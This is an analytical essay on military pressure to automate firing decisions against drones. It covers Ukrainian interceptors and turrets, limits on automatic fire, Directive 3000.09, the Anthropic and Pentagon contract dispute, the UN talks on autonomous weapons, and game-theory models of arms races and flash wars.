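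The turrets still account for only a small share of interceptions. *Dozens of Russian drones fell to gun turrets over Kyiv* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that the defence ministry credits them with shooting down dozens of drones over the capital in a month and more than 60 in a private air defence project. Earlier that month the ministry had given the figure of 60 for all private teams together, so other weapons may have made some of those kills. Even if turrets shot down all 60 in October, that would be less than 1% of that month's interceptions.

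UNITED24 says the turrets use AI for "automated fire control". In military usage, fire control usually means the calculations needed to aim, so the phrase doesn't show that the gun fires by itself. A turret can find, follow and aim at a drone automatically but still fire only when a person presses the trigger. However, a jet drone crosses the last two kilometres in 18 seconds, so that person's approval could easily become a formality.

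### Too few pilots

Defenders have three main reasons to automate, some more closely tied to cost than others. One is the shortage of pilots. Flying a fast interceptor into a Shahed takes great skill, and Inside Unmanned Systems notes that Ukraine has to take potential pilots from other units that need them.

If an interceptor pilot can reach drones within 20 km of the launch site, covering Ukraine's roughly 600,000 square kilometres would take about 480 sites. Keeping one pilot on duty at each site in three shifts would take about 1,400 pilots, which seems achievable. But if ten drones cross one site's area together and each pilot can fly only one interceptor at a time, the site needs ten pilots on duty. Ten at every site would take more than 14,000 pilots. Ukraine can concentrate its pilots near cities and likely routes, but Russia can then change the routes.

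Automatic final guidance is only a limited help with these numbers, because a pilot still has to fly most of the way to the target. Its main benefit is that fewer flights fail. Raising the success rate from a third to 95% would cut the average number of flights per kill from three to just over one, so the same pilots could stop almost three times as many drones. It also lets less skilled pilots do the job.

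For one person to handle several drones at once, engineers must also automate the rest of the flight, or use guns that find their own targets. There are few figures on how many targets one operator can handle. R. K. Narang, a retired Indian Air Force officer, told Khan that India needs a single operator to be able to run five or six linked guns, each firing at a different drone, but he did not say that any crew had done this.

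Ukraine is short of interceptor pilots because cheap drones arrive in the thousands and it saves money on each interceptor by having a person fly it.

### Jamming

Jamming can cut the radio link between an interceptor and its pilot. Automatic guidance can still finish the attack if the pilot has already marked a target, but otherwise the interceptor is probably lost.

The clearest evidence that jamming encourages automation comes from the attacking side. *Anti-MESH Dome Deployed in Kyiv to Disrupt Shahed Communications* (Safronov, November 2026) reported a large jamming system meant to stop Russian operators from steering Shaheds by remote control. Kyiv now has two such systems, which together block satellite navigation and radio control. Autonomous drones that need neither still hit the city, according to Serhii Beskrestnov, a government adviser cited in UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine’s Electronic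 Warfare Defenses Can’t Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones*.

Jamming is also a plausible reason to automate interceptors, but it has less evidence behind it than the pilot shortage does. In LB.ua's interview *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026), Maksym Savanevskyi makes the general point that jamming may become less effective against drones that use AI for final guidance. But interceptors usually fly over Ukrainian territory, far from many of Russia's jammers, so they probably face less jamming than attack drones at the front. Ukraine's own jamming domes might interfere with them unless the interceptors use other frequencies.

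Some militaries have countered jamming without automating their drones. A drone can trail a thin fibre-optic cable that carries the video and commands, so there is no radio signal to jam and a person stays in control throughout the flight. Inside Unmanned Systems reports that about 10% of Ukraine's drone production uses fibre optics. However, the cable would probably be awkward for an interceptor that has to climb several kilometres and turn sharply at over 300 km/h.

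A weapon's vulnerability to jamming depends only partly on its cost. An enemy can jam the links of expensive weapons too, but an expensive missile often has its own seeker and can finish the attack without a link. The Sting interceptor drone needs its link because a pilot, rather than a seeker, guides it to the target.

### Faster drones

Katola (2026) reports in *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills* that jet drones can cut the time Ukraine's mobile gun crews have to react from about a minute to as little as six seconds. A jet drone at 400 km/h flies a little over twice as fast as a propeller-driven Shahed, which would reduce a minute only to about 27 seconds, so the six-second figure must describe cases in which the drone flies even faster or the crew see it later.

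Ihnat gives this loss of time as a reason for using automatic turrets. The difference in October's interception rates, 89% against 66%, fits that explanation but doesn't prove it. Jet drones also outrun most interceptor drones, so even a crew that decided instantly would need something fast enough to hit them. More radar aircraft and faster interceptors might close much of the gap while leaving the decision to fire with people.

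Jet drones add to the pressure to automate because they leave defenders less time to respond, not because they are cheap. According to Ukrainian experts cited by UNITED24 Media, a modern jet drone costs $100,000 to $200,000, about three to six times as much as the $35,000 Shahed used in earlier calculations. Two Patriot missiles cost 40 to 80 times as much as a jet drone, compared with 229 times as much as the Shahed, so the cost ratio has improved for the defender. Cost may still play an indirect part if Russia bought jet drones because guns and cheap interceptors had become too good at stopping slow ones.

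### Following a target and choosing one

"Autonomous" can describe two different abilities of a drone. With automatic pursuit, a person picks out an object and the drone follows it. With automatic choice, people give the drone a search area and a description of a target, and the drone attacks whatever its software classifies as a match. The kind of final guidance described above is automatic pursuit. The software can still lose the marked drone and lock on to another object, but a person has looked at the target first.

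Russia appears to have used a drone that selected its target automatically. Katola (2026), in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, reports that Ukrainian investigators found a small Nvidia computer in the drone's wreckage and could still read its object-recognition software.

Ukraine's defence ministry prohibits fully autonomous operation and requires a person to verify the target in the final stages of an interception, according to UNITED24 Media. Ukrainian soldiers said in Radio Europa Liberă's *Ucraina testează drone bazate pe IA* (2026) that, as of October 2026, people still decide whether to attack. In practice, a drone may pursue a target automatically but may not decide to attack it.

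The rule may be less secure than it sounds. UNITED24 Media also writes that Ukraine has no official policy or framework for autonomous weapons that use AI, which suggests that the ministry could change its rules without much public debate. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone engineer, says that about two years earlier, ten drones with no connection to an operator killed Russian soldiers in an attack near Bakhmut. This is one person's account of attack drones rather than defensive ones, and the current rule may not have existed then.

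The rule also conflicts with the main benefit of final guidance, which is that it works after the link is lost. If a person has to verify the target just before impact, jamming can still stop the interception. If a person only has to verify the target when the pilot marks it, the interceptor can complete the interception without the link, but the pilot can't call it off after noticing a mistake.

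Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, calls the idea of a human in the loop "a nonsensical argument", because operators nearly always come under pressure to defer to the machine. This criticism is more convincing for a gun turret than for a Sting, whose pilot has to find the target and may watch it for minutes. The turret's operator may see a target for a few seconds, already labelled by the computer.

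Automatic target selection would be less dangerous in Ukraine than in most places, because Ukraine closed its airspace to airliners in 2022. But Ukrainian pilots hunt Shaheds in helicopters, Yak-52 training aircraft and A-22 ultralights. An A-22 flies about as fast as a propeller-driven Shahed, so a computer that selected targets by speed might well target an A-22 by mistake. Automatic selection would be riskier in the Gulf, where airliner traffic is heavy and Kuwaiti forces mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es in March 2026.

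### A proposal for fighter guns

In a December 2026 opinion article, Tyler Rogoway, editor-in-chief of the defence news site TWZ, proposed letting a fighter's computer fly the aircraft and fire its gun during attacks on drones.

Pilots can shoot down drones with guns. *From laser to F-16 cannon* (Katola, 2026) reports that Ukrainian F-16s have hit jet drones this way. But Rogoway explains that guns are usually a last resort. The pilot has to fly close behind a small, slow object, often at night and near the ground, and risks colliding with it, flying into the explosion or crashing. Shells that miss can land miles away.

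Under the proposal, the pilot would choose the target drone and pick one of several programmed attacks, depending on the weather and what was on the ground below. The computer would then steer the jet, fire as few shells as possible from as far away as it could, and turn away. The pilot would be on the loop for the shot itself, watching and able to abort at any time.

Cost is a direct motive for automation. Rogoway estimates that a gun attack would cost hundreds or thousands of dollars, compared with tens of thousands for a guided rocket. The gun is the aircraft's cheapest weapon, but it is too dangerous for pilots to use routinely by hand, so militaries would need automation to save this money. Rogoway also wants faster attacks when drones arrive in large groups.

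The weak point is identifying the target. Rogoway argues that the computer could attack using radar alone in bad weather, when the camera pod doesn't work well. But the crew use that pod to see what they are about to shoot. Without it, a pilot supervising the attack would have no independent evidence that the target was a drone. The air force could avoid this by allowing automatic gun attacks only after someone had identified the target by sight, but it would then lose some of the benefit in cloud and fog.

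### Defending cheaply with people in control

Ukraine's experience is good evidence that a military can counter cheap drones without taking people out of firing decisions. In March 2026, its interceptor systems shot down more than 33,000 Russian drones of various types, a record at the time, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Russia was launching about 7,000 long-range attack drones a month that year, so most of the 33,000 must have been smaller ones. Inside Unmanned Systems reported that spring that automatic final guidance was not yet widely used, so people probably flew most of the interceptor drones by hand all the way to the target.

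Interceptor drones also solved much of Ukraine's money problem. Ukraine built 100,000 of them in 2025, according to Khan. Even when it uses three Sting interceptors for each Shahed, it spends far less than Russia does, and it still stops nearly nine in ten of the propeller-driven drones. A country with enough trained pilots, and enough warning to send them to the right places, could plausibly do the same without automatic fire.

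Training pilots is slow, and a military at war loses skilled people. Automatic final guidance is attractive partly because software can be copied faster than pilots can be trained. It has a limited effect on human control as long as the pilot still chooses the target. A government that wants to keep people in control can therefore automate the final approach, train more pilots and keep target selection with the pilots.

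Some weapons could also reduce the number of decisions people have to make. Leonidas, a microwave weapon that disables drones' electronics, defeated 49 drones in a single engagement at a demonstration in August 2025, according to Inside Unmanned Systems. One approval could cover the whole group, whereas 49 separate approvals at 10 seconds each would take more than eight minutes. But the officer in charge would need to be sure that no friendly aircraft was among the drones, because the weapon affects everything in its beam.

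## Limits that keep people in firing decisions

A military that lets a weapon fire without approval for each shot can still decide beforehand where, when and at what the weapon may fire. Governments can also restrict which weapons their forces build. Suppliers can try to impose similar restrictions from outside, and so can other countries through treaties.

### Technical limits on automatic fire

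| Limit | What it helps prevent | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Shots at aircraft outside a chosen sector | A friendly aircraft strays into the sector, or the system has its bearings wrong |
| Time | Automatic fire after a raid has ended | Friendly jets return during the raid, or an attack comes outside the set hours |
| Altitude | Shots at airliners cruising far above a low-flying threat | Airliners and jets also fly low near runways |
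| Speed | Shots at aircraft slower than the expected missile | Many drones fly as slowly as light aircraft |
| Type of target | Automatic shots at anything the computer labels an aircraft | The computer labels a jet as a missile |
| Safe corridor | Shots at friendly aircraft on an agreed route | A pilot leaves the route, or an enemy drone uses it |
| Abort command | A hit after the crew has noticed a mistake | The crew notices too late, or the command doesn't reach the interceptor |

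Most of these limits depend on an accurate track. When an Iranian Tor launcher shot down Flight 752, its bearings were off by more than 100 degrees. For an aircraft 10 km away, a 100-degree error puts the track about 15 km from the aircraft's true position (2 × 10 × sin 50°). A rule against automatic fire along the airport's departure routes would therefore have covered the wrong area.

Combining limits helps less than multiplication suggests. Suppose 10% of friendly flights cross the sector where a battery may fire automatically, and 10% fly below its altitude limit. If the two were unrelated, only 1% of flights would do both. But if the sector covers the approach to a runway, nearly every jet that crosses it will be flying low, and the share will be close to 10%.

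Time limits have a similar weakness, because a raid may come in the hour when most friendly jets are in the air. Allowing automatic fire for one hour a day instead of 24 would cut the risk to friendly aircraft by 96% if they flew evenly through the day, but by less if more of them flew during that hour. A timer that returned the battery to semi-automatic mode would at least help a crew that had forgotten which mode it was in, as the officer in charge may have done before the F/A-18 shootdown in 2003.

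Safe corridors, which the Defense Science Board recommended after that war, require pilots and air defenders to plan together. A damaged jet may be unable to follow its assigned route. An enemy who discovers a corridor can send drones along it, so the defenders have to keep changing it. After each change, some pilot or battery may still be using the old one.

A supervisor can abort an interceptor only while it is in flight, and can't recall a shell fired from a gun at all. Suppose a battery wrongly fires an interceptor at a friendly jet that is 20 km away and approaching at 250 metres per second. If the interceptor averages 1,000 metres per second, it reaches the jet in 16 seconds. A supervisor who has been following the track and needs 10 seconds to judge it can still abort the shot, but one who has to catch up first and needs 25 seconds can't. If the jet is only 10 km away, the interceptor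 reaches it in 8 seconds, before either supervisor can act.

An area limit can also leave the choice of target to software, with a person deciding only where the drone may attack. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, reports that a Swedish drone chose a target and successfully bombed it, relying on a map that a person had drawn.

When a person draws the area in which software may select targets, their control depends largely on the area's size. If there are two civilian vehicles per square kilometre and the software mistakes 1% of them for targets, an area of 1 km² contains an average of 0.02 false targets, and one of 100 km² contains two. A person who draws a small area may be able to check everything in it beforehand, although vehicles can drive in afterwards. This problem is harder for air defenders, because aircraft cross their sectors in minutes.

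### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon issued its policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, in November 2012 and last updated it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). From the start, its purpose was to reduce failures that could lead a weapon to attack unintended targets. The 2023 rewrite expanded the text from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and a working group, but Breaking Defense reported that it imposed no major new limits. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the rewrite an inadequate response to the risks.

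The directive's central standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment", does not require a person to approve each shot. A commander can exercise that judgment before an attack by deciding to switch on an automatic weapon and setting its limits.

Other parts of the directive are easier to test. A weapon must complete its attack within the period and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get more input from the operator. Operators must be able to understand the controls and see what the system is doing. The armed services must certify that training enables operators to exercise appropriate judgement.

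Under the directive, a weapon is semi-autonomous if it attacks only individual targets or a "specific target group" that an operator has selected, such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft. A class of targets, such as a model of aircraft, does not count as a specific group. A weapon is semi-autonomous if an officer approves firing at ten missiles already on the screen, but autonomous if the officer writes a rule that covers every fast, low track from the north. An interceptor drone that follows the target its pilot has marked is semi-autonomous, even if the pilot no longer steers it.

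Autonomous weapons generally need the two-stage senior review described earlier. In the first stage, officials check that the design leaves room for human judgement, accounts for the risk to anything other than the target and includes a realistic test plan. In the second, they look for evidence that the weapon, its controls and the operators' training work as planned, and that engineers can correct unintended behaviour quickly. A substantial change to the software, the targets or the place of use requires a new review. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the review if the military need is urgent.

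### The exemption for defence against mass attacks

Supervised weapons that defend crewed sites and vehicles against mass or very fast attacks are exempt from senior review. This exemption is fairly narrow, but it has some important gaps. It covers only weapons that fire at equipment rather than people, but its wording doesn't exclude aircraft with people inside, such as a friendly jet or an airliner. "Local defence" can include networked weapons that are not at the base they protect. The directive requires that an operator be able to intervene "before unacceptable levels of damage occur" but sets no minimum time for doing so. A second exemption, for supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, doesn't mention mass or very fast attacks.

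Exempt weapons still have to pass testing and a legal review, and officials must document why the exemption applies. Commanders also need specific approval to use an exempt weapon for another purpose, such as hunting vehicles with a gun that protects a base from missile raids.

The exemption is the clearest sign that pressure from mass attacks has shaped American policy. A crew may have only seconds to act during a raid, but that is a poor reason to skip the review, which senior officials carry out long before anyone fires the weapon. The directive doesn't explain the exemption. A more plausible reason is that the United States had used Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot for decades before 2012 and saw supervised defence as a familiar risk. The 2003 shootdowns involved a supervised defence of this kind, so that confidence looks too high for weapons that share airspace with friendly aircraft.

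These weapons skip the senior review, so ordinary purchasing rules matter more for them. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued guidance in November 2026 intended to reform the Pentagon's lengthy approval processes for counter-drone weapons. Faster approval could get useful defences to bases sooner, but it would be risky if it meant less testing of how well they recognise friendly aircraft.

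### The 2026 revision

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive by 3 September and required a review every year after that. Just Security described the update as still pending in late July, and there appear to be no public reports of a new version since.

The memorandum calls for faster adoption of military AI and for "controllable" systems, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and take corrective action. An automatic weapon supervised by a crew could meet that definition even if the crew didn't approve any shots, so the memorandum doesn't clearly call for either more or less human approval.

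CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the new version should explicitly cover the software that chooses targets and directs weapons, as well as the weapons themselves. In a drone defence network, each interceptor might only follow the target assigned to it, and so look semi-autonomous on its own, while a central computer decides which objects to attack. Under CSIS's definition, that computer would be an autonomous weapon system. The proposal would widen the rules but might not slow the adoption of autonomy, because CSIS also wants the military to experiment with it sooner.

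### Has air defence lowered the standard?

The campaign group Article 36 introduced the term "meaningful human control" in 2013, and it became central to the international debate about autonomous weapons. Bode and Watts argue that air defence has been weakening the idea. As militaries handed more tasks to computers, operators went from controlling weapons to supervising them. Air defences seemed acceptable because they worked within strict limits, so few people questioned how little the operators could do. In their view, decades of use have made a small human role seem normal, which undercuts diplomats trying to write a stronger standard.

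Bode and Watts would put three conditions into international law: the operator must understand how the system selects targets and where it tends to go wrong, know enough about the situation, and be able to question the computer's choice. They would also require that the operator be able to abort. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 probably did not meet the three conditions. The Army had not taught crews about the system's misclassification problem, this crew had poor communications, and the Army had trained its operators to trust the system.

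There is good evidence that the operator's role shrank, including Hawley's account of the Patriot programme. The effect on international standards is harder to establish. Bode and Watts infer an unspoken norm from how militaries build and use their weapons, but people can tolerate a practice in one setting without accepting it elsewhere. The U.S. Army has also moved in the other direction by now requiring crews to engage aircraft manually.

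The main reply is that shooting down missiles near a ship is very different from a general licence to attack. A missile diving at a ship is hostile because of what it is doing, whoever launched it. A Phalanx gun covers a small area, and a correct shot kills nobody. A weapon that hunts for soldiers has to tell fighters from civilians and from soldiers trying to surrender. Approving a Phalanx therefore doesn't commit a government to approving one that hunts for soldiers.

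This reply is convincing for short-range guns but much weaker for Patriot, which can reach aircraft far from the site it protects and has killed friendly aircrew in what was supposed to be a narrow defensive task. It also doesn't fully answer the worry about precedent, because the limits that make air defence acceptable can loosen over time. The American exemption already covers the defence of uncrewed vehicles as well as crewed sites.

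Air defence does not account for every autonomous weapon. Russia appears to have used a drone that chose its own target, and Ukrainian jamming explains that at least as well as any standard set by Patriot or Aegis.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, tried to limit autonomous weapons through its terms for supplying the military. It had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for all lawful purposes.

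These positions were far apart because American policy doesn't ban autonomous weapons. Directive 3000.09 "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to a description of the 2023 version quoted by Breaking Defense. "All lawful purposes" could therefore include an autonomous weapon that had passed the senior review.

After the negotiations failed, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which restricted the use of Claude by the military and by defence contractors in Pentagon work. The June memorandum required agencies to prevent companies from disabling, degrading or blocking an AI system that American forces depend on. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* linked this requirement to the dispute with Anthropic. The memorandum also required agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies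 that repeatedly act against the policy, though agencies can grant exceptions of up to a year.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two legal designations. In August 2026, a federal judge in San Francisco found one of them unlawful. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority held that the Pentagon had enough reason to consider continuing to use Claude in its systems a national security risk. Anthropic said it disagreed and was considering further review. The ruling concerned the Pentagon's power to exclude a supplier, so it did not settle how much human control a weapon needs.

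Both sides had a serious argument. A commander who depends on a system needs to know that the supplier won't withdraw it during a war. But a company may know better than its customer how its model fails, and a contract can set a firmer limit than a requirement for "appropriate" judgement does. The military can avoid such a limit by switching suppliers, so the limit would be more durable if every capable supplier demanded it or Congress made it law. A Senate panel has approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), but its approval does not make them law.

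The dispute does not appear to have been about air defence specifically. Anthropic's condition might cover a Patriot battery in automatic mode, depending on what "fully autonomous" means. The battery would not count as fully autonomous under Hawley's definitions, because a supervisor can still stop it from firing, but the Pentagon's directive classes such a battery as one kind of autonomous weapon.

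### The UN talks

The main international talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified. Its members decide by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted negotiations on a binding agreement to begin by the end of 2026. Before the conference in Geneva that November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting those negotiations.

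The conference ended on 21 November without a commitment to binding rules. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the countries agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026) reports that the chair, Julien Thöni, described this as an agreement to start drafting an international instrument. Such an instrument need not be legally binding, so the chair's description does not contradict campaigners' complaint that the mandate was "watered-down".

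Nearly 100 countries had supported negotiations on a legally binding ban. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* that Russia blocked formal negotiations. Campaigners also accused the United States of opposing stronger language.

Any agreement will have to define which weapons it covers, and negotiators still haven't agreed how. The seven countries sought rules to prevent or limit machines killing without human control or accountability. An air defence that fires only at missiles might fall outside such rules, because it isn't meant to kill anyone. One that can fire at crewed aircraft would be harder to exclude. The table applies three possible standards to a short-range gun, a long-range battery and an attack drone.

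| Standard | Phalanx firing automatically at missiles | Patriot in automatic mode | Attack drone that chooses its own target |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon's directive | Allowed without senior review | Allowed without senior review for local defence against time-critical or saturation attacks | Allowed after senior review |
| Bode and Watts's three conditions | Doubtful, because the crew has only seconds to question a target | Depends on the crew's training, information and time | Not allowed if nobody can question its choice |
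| A ban on any shot without human approval | Not allowed | Not allowed | Not allowed |

A total ban would be the easiest standard to state, but it would require navies to give up guns that serve as a last defence against missiles that can arrive too quickly for a person to approve the shot. Countries that already rely on these guns would probably refuse to sign. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots avoided this problem in 2020 by treating Phalanx and Iron Dome as already under meaningful human control.

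A treaty could instead allow automatic fire at uncrewed missiles and drones but require human approval before a weapon fires at a crewed aircraft. Like the U.S. Army's manual-fire rule, this would fail to protect pilots and passengers if the computer labelled their jet as a missile. So the treaty would also need to require independent evidence of a target's identity, or ban automatic fire in airspace that friendly and civilian aircraft use.

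## When one military's automation presses its rivals to follow

A Ukrainian gun crew has the same few seconds to stop a Shahed whether a Russian officer or a computer chose the drone's target. If Russia began requiring human approval for every attack, Ukraine would still face thousands of drones a month and still want turrets that aim themselves. A defender in this position automates because of the number and speed of incoming weapons, whatever rules the attacker follows.

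Two rivals may also automate because each fears that the other will decide faster. A military that knew its enemy's officers approved every shot would then have less reason to stop requiring approval for its own. Only this mutual fear produces an arms race, and most of the automatic modes described so far arose for other reasons. The US Navy built Aegis to survive Soviet missile raids, and would have needed it no matter how Soviet officers authorised their launches.

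Even mutual fear may not count as an arms race in the strict sense. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, cites a definition under which two rivals must drive each other's defence spending up by more than 10% a year. Military AI was far from causing such growth in 2020, when it took about 0.7% of the American defence budget. Scharre prefers the term "security dilemma", in which one state makes itself safer in ways that make others less safe, but accepts "arms race in speed" as a looser description.

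### The argument for a race in speed

The argument has four premises:

1. The side that decides faster wins.
2. Human approval slows decisions.
3. The rival will automate.
4. The gain in speed is worth more than the errors that come with it.

Many officers believe that the faster side wins. General Dan Caine, the top American officer, says that advantage will go to the side that can see, understand, decide and act first (Harper 2026, *Joint Chiefs chairman says U.S. forces must prepare to be ‘hunted’*). This is most plausible when two weapons can destroy each other within seconds. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, Altmann and Sauer (2017) expect autonomous combat aircraft to beat remotely controlled ones, partly because a signal takes time to reach a distant operator and return. Speed helps much less when a launcher needs 45 minutes to reload. It also doesn't make a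 bad decision better, and the political scientist Michael Horowitz warns in NTI's *Risky Business* that a country fighting at machine speed may lose sooner.

Human approval slows a single shot, but the delay matters only if nothing else is holding up the defence. Officers can also recover some of that time by approving targets in groups or in advance.

A military that expects its rival to automate is often guessing. In 2016 Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defence, said the United States would leave lethal decisions to machines only where events move faster than people can react, such as in cyber warfare. But he added that it might face "a competitor who is more willing to delegate authority to machines". Altmann and Sauer explain that promises do little to calm this fear because a drone that needs human approval to fire can look identical to one that doesn't. The difference may be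 one checkbox in the software. Militaries would not let rivals inspect their code, and they could change it within minutes of an inspection anyway.

Fear that a rival is developing a weapon can lead a military to adopt it before anyone knows whether it works. Scharre notes that Germany took up chemical weapons in the First World War partly because it feared French research on poison gas. Soldiers on both sides suffered, and neither army gained a significant advantage.

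Militaries accept accidents that few companies would. Scharre reports that accidents caused nearly 32% of American military deaths from 2006 to 2020. While developing the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft with tilting rotors, the Pentagon ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition. That condition later caused a crash that killed 19 people. But errors can also lead a military to restore human approval. After the second Patriot shootdown in 2003, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing without its permission. This was easier than it would be against a strong rival, because Iraq was firing few missiles.

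### A two-player example

Suppose countries A and B each choose whether to keep human approval or automate. In the table, A's payoff comes first, and higher numbers are better.

| | B keeps approval | B automates |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps approval | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A automates | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B keeps human approval, A gets 4 by automating and 3 by keeping approval. If B automates, A gets 2 by automating and 1 by keeping approval. A does better by automating whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore automate and get 2, although each would get 3 if both kept approval. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

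If accidents, such as shooting down friendly jets by mistake, reduce the payoff of any side that automates by c, then automating alone yields 4 − c instead of 3, and matching an automated rival yields 2 − c instead of 1. Automation gains a side 1 before accidents in both cases, so once c exceeds 1, each side does better by keeping human approval, whatever its rival does.

Each government's beliefs about c can therefore decide the outcome. Suppose c is actually 1.5 but both governments think it is 0.5. They automate, each expecting a payoff of 1.5, and each gets 0.5. If they had known the true value, both would have kept human approval and received 3.

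The opposite mistake, overestimating the penalty for automating, does no harm if both sides make it. If the true penalty is 0.5 and both think it is 1.5, they keep human approval and get 3 each, twice what they would get if both automated. But if only A overestimates the penalty, B automates alone and gets 3.5 while A gets 1.

A gains 2 if B keeps human approval, whatever A itself chooses. A therefore has a selfish reason to convince B that accidents are damaging, and one way is to share evidence of its own. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement under which militaries would exchange information about deployed systems that use machine learning. The proposal is modelled on the Cold War agreement about incidents at sea.

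Good evidence about accidents is scarce, though. Reliably detecting a friendly-fire rate like Patriot's in 2003 would take tens of thousands of flights. Horowitz also expects people to overestimate a new technology at first and trust it too little once it has improved. If he is right, militaries may be most tempted to race early on, when the weapons are least reliable.

The example so far counts only the harm to the side that automates. A country bears the whole loss when it shoots down its own jet, but an accidental clash hurts its rival too. Suppose each side's errors do 1.6 of damage, split evenly between the two countries. Each government weighs only its own 0.8, so each still does better by automating. Once both have automated, each loses 0.8 from its own errors and 0.8 from its rival's, and ends up with 0.4 instead of 3. Friendly fire is therefore a stronger restraint on automation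 than the risk of starting a war by accident, at least for a government that considers only its own losses.

The payoffs also determine how much promises can achieve. If the payoff from automating alone were 3.5 instead of 4, and accidents reduced the payoff by 0.75 only for a side that automated, each side would do better to keep human approval if its rival kept it (3 against 2.75) and to automate if its rival automated (1.25 against 1). Each side would want to do whatever it expected the other to do, which game theorists call a stag hunt. Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, notes that the political scientist Robert Jervis analysed the security dilemma as both a stag hunt and a prisoner's dilemma. Believable promises would be enough to keep both sides in a stag hunt from automating, but in a prisoner's dilemma each side would still gain by breaking its promise.

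Rivals in a prisoner's dilemma can sometimes sustain restraint because they face the same choice every year. Suppose each keeps human approval of firing decisions until it catches the other automating, then automates permanently. With the payoffs in the table and no accidents, a government that cheats gains 1 a year until its rival finds out and loses 1 a year afterwards. If discovery takes one year, a government has no incentive to cheat if it values next year's payoff at least half as much as this year's. If discovery takes five years, that threshold rises to 87%.

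Restraint depends heavily on how soon each side can catch the other cheating. Altmann and Sauer suggest sealed recorders that log all the data passing between a weapon and its operators. A country accused of illegal use would hand the encrypted logs to an international body. The logs might expose cheating after an attack, but they would do little to reveal an automatic mode that nobody had yet used.

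### Flash war

Scharre also worries, as do Altmann and Sauer, that once both sides have automated, their systems might react to each other so quickly that a small incident becomes a battle before anyone can intervene. This is usually called a "flash war", after the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when high-speed computer trading contributed to a sudden collapse in American share prices.

Altmann and Sauer imagine two drone swarms close together during a political crisis. Each swarm's software has to respond to signs of attack within a split second, because a swarm that waits may not survive. One swarm mistakes a glint of sunlight for a rocket flame and opens fire. The other, now under real attack, fires back. Neither military could have tested this encounter beforehand, because doing so would have required the other's software.

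Whether such an exchange grows depends on how strongly each side replies. Suppose every shot draws an average of 1.5 in return and each round of replies takes two seconds. One mistaken shot then leads to about 58 shots in the tenth round, 20 seconds later. If every shot draws an average of only half a shot, the exchange soon dies out. A military could reduce the danger by limiting how many shots a swarm may fire before a person approves more, but the swarm might then lose to an enemy without that limit.

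Defences such as Phalanx are much less likely to start a flash war, because they fire at incoming missiles, not at the launchers. Weapons that automatically fire back at the source of an attack are more dangerous, and Altmann and Sauer note that some already exist. Distance also reduces the risk, because a propeller-driven drone takes 400 seconds to fly 20 km, which gives commanders time to telephone each other. The danger is therefore greatest when the weapons are very fast or very close together.

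No known war has started or escalated in this way, and the evidence comes mostly from analogies. Besides the flash crash, Altmann and Sauer cite two booksellers on Amazon whose pricing programs reacted to each other in 2011 until a biology textbook cost $23.7 million. These cases show that simple programs can produce absurd results together, but a drone swarm, unlike these programs, is limited by its ammunition and range. Stock exchanges also have "circuit breakers" that halt trading when prices move too fast. A regulator can impose these on every trader, whereas rival states would have to agree on any equivalent.

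Cold War false alarms are closer to the military case. A Soviet warning system reported sunlight on clouds as a nuclear attack, and an American one did the same with a training tape. Both times, people checked and held back. These alarms are good evidence that warning systems fail and that people can catch the mistake if they have a few minutes, but they can't show how often automatic weapons would have fired.

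Altmann and Sauer add that this kind of escalation would not occur if only one side had such weapons. Scharre thinks combat will take decades to become too fast for people to follow, according to Luisa Rodriguez's summary of an interview with him.

### What officials say about the pressure

American officials talk openly of a race, but often mean a race to build more weapons or adopt AI sooner. In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defence, announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Plans Mass Autonomous Weapons Deployment* quotes her saying that Replicator would help overcome China's "biggest advantage, which is mass". Her stated motive was to match China's numbers, in the hope of saturating an enemy's defences.

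Using weapons in large numbers could still reduce human control. In *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*, Bajak (2023) reports that officials insisted people would always be in control, while outside experts expected people to end up as supervisors, especially of swarms.

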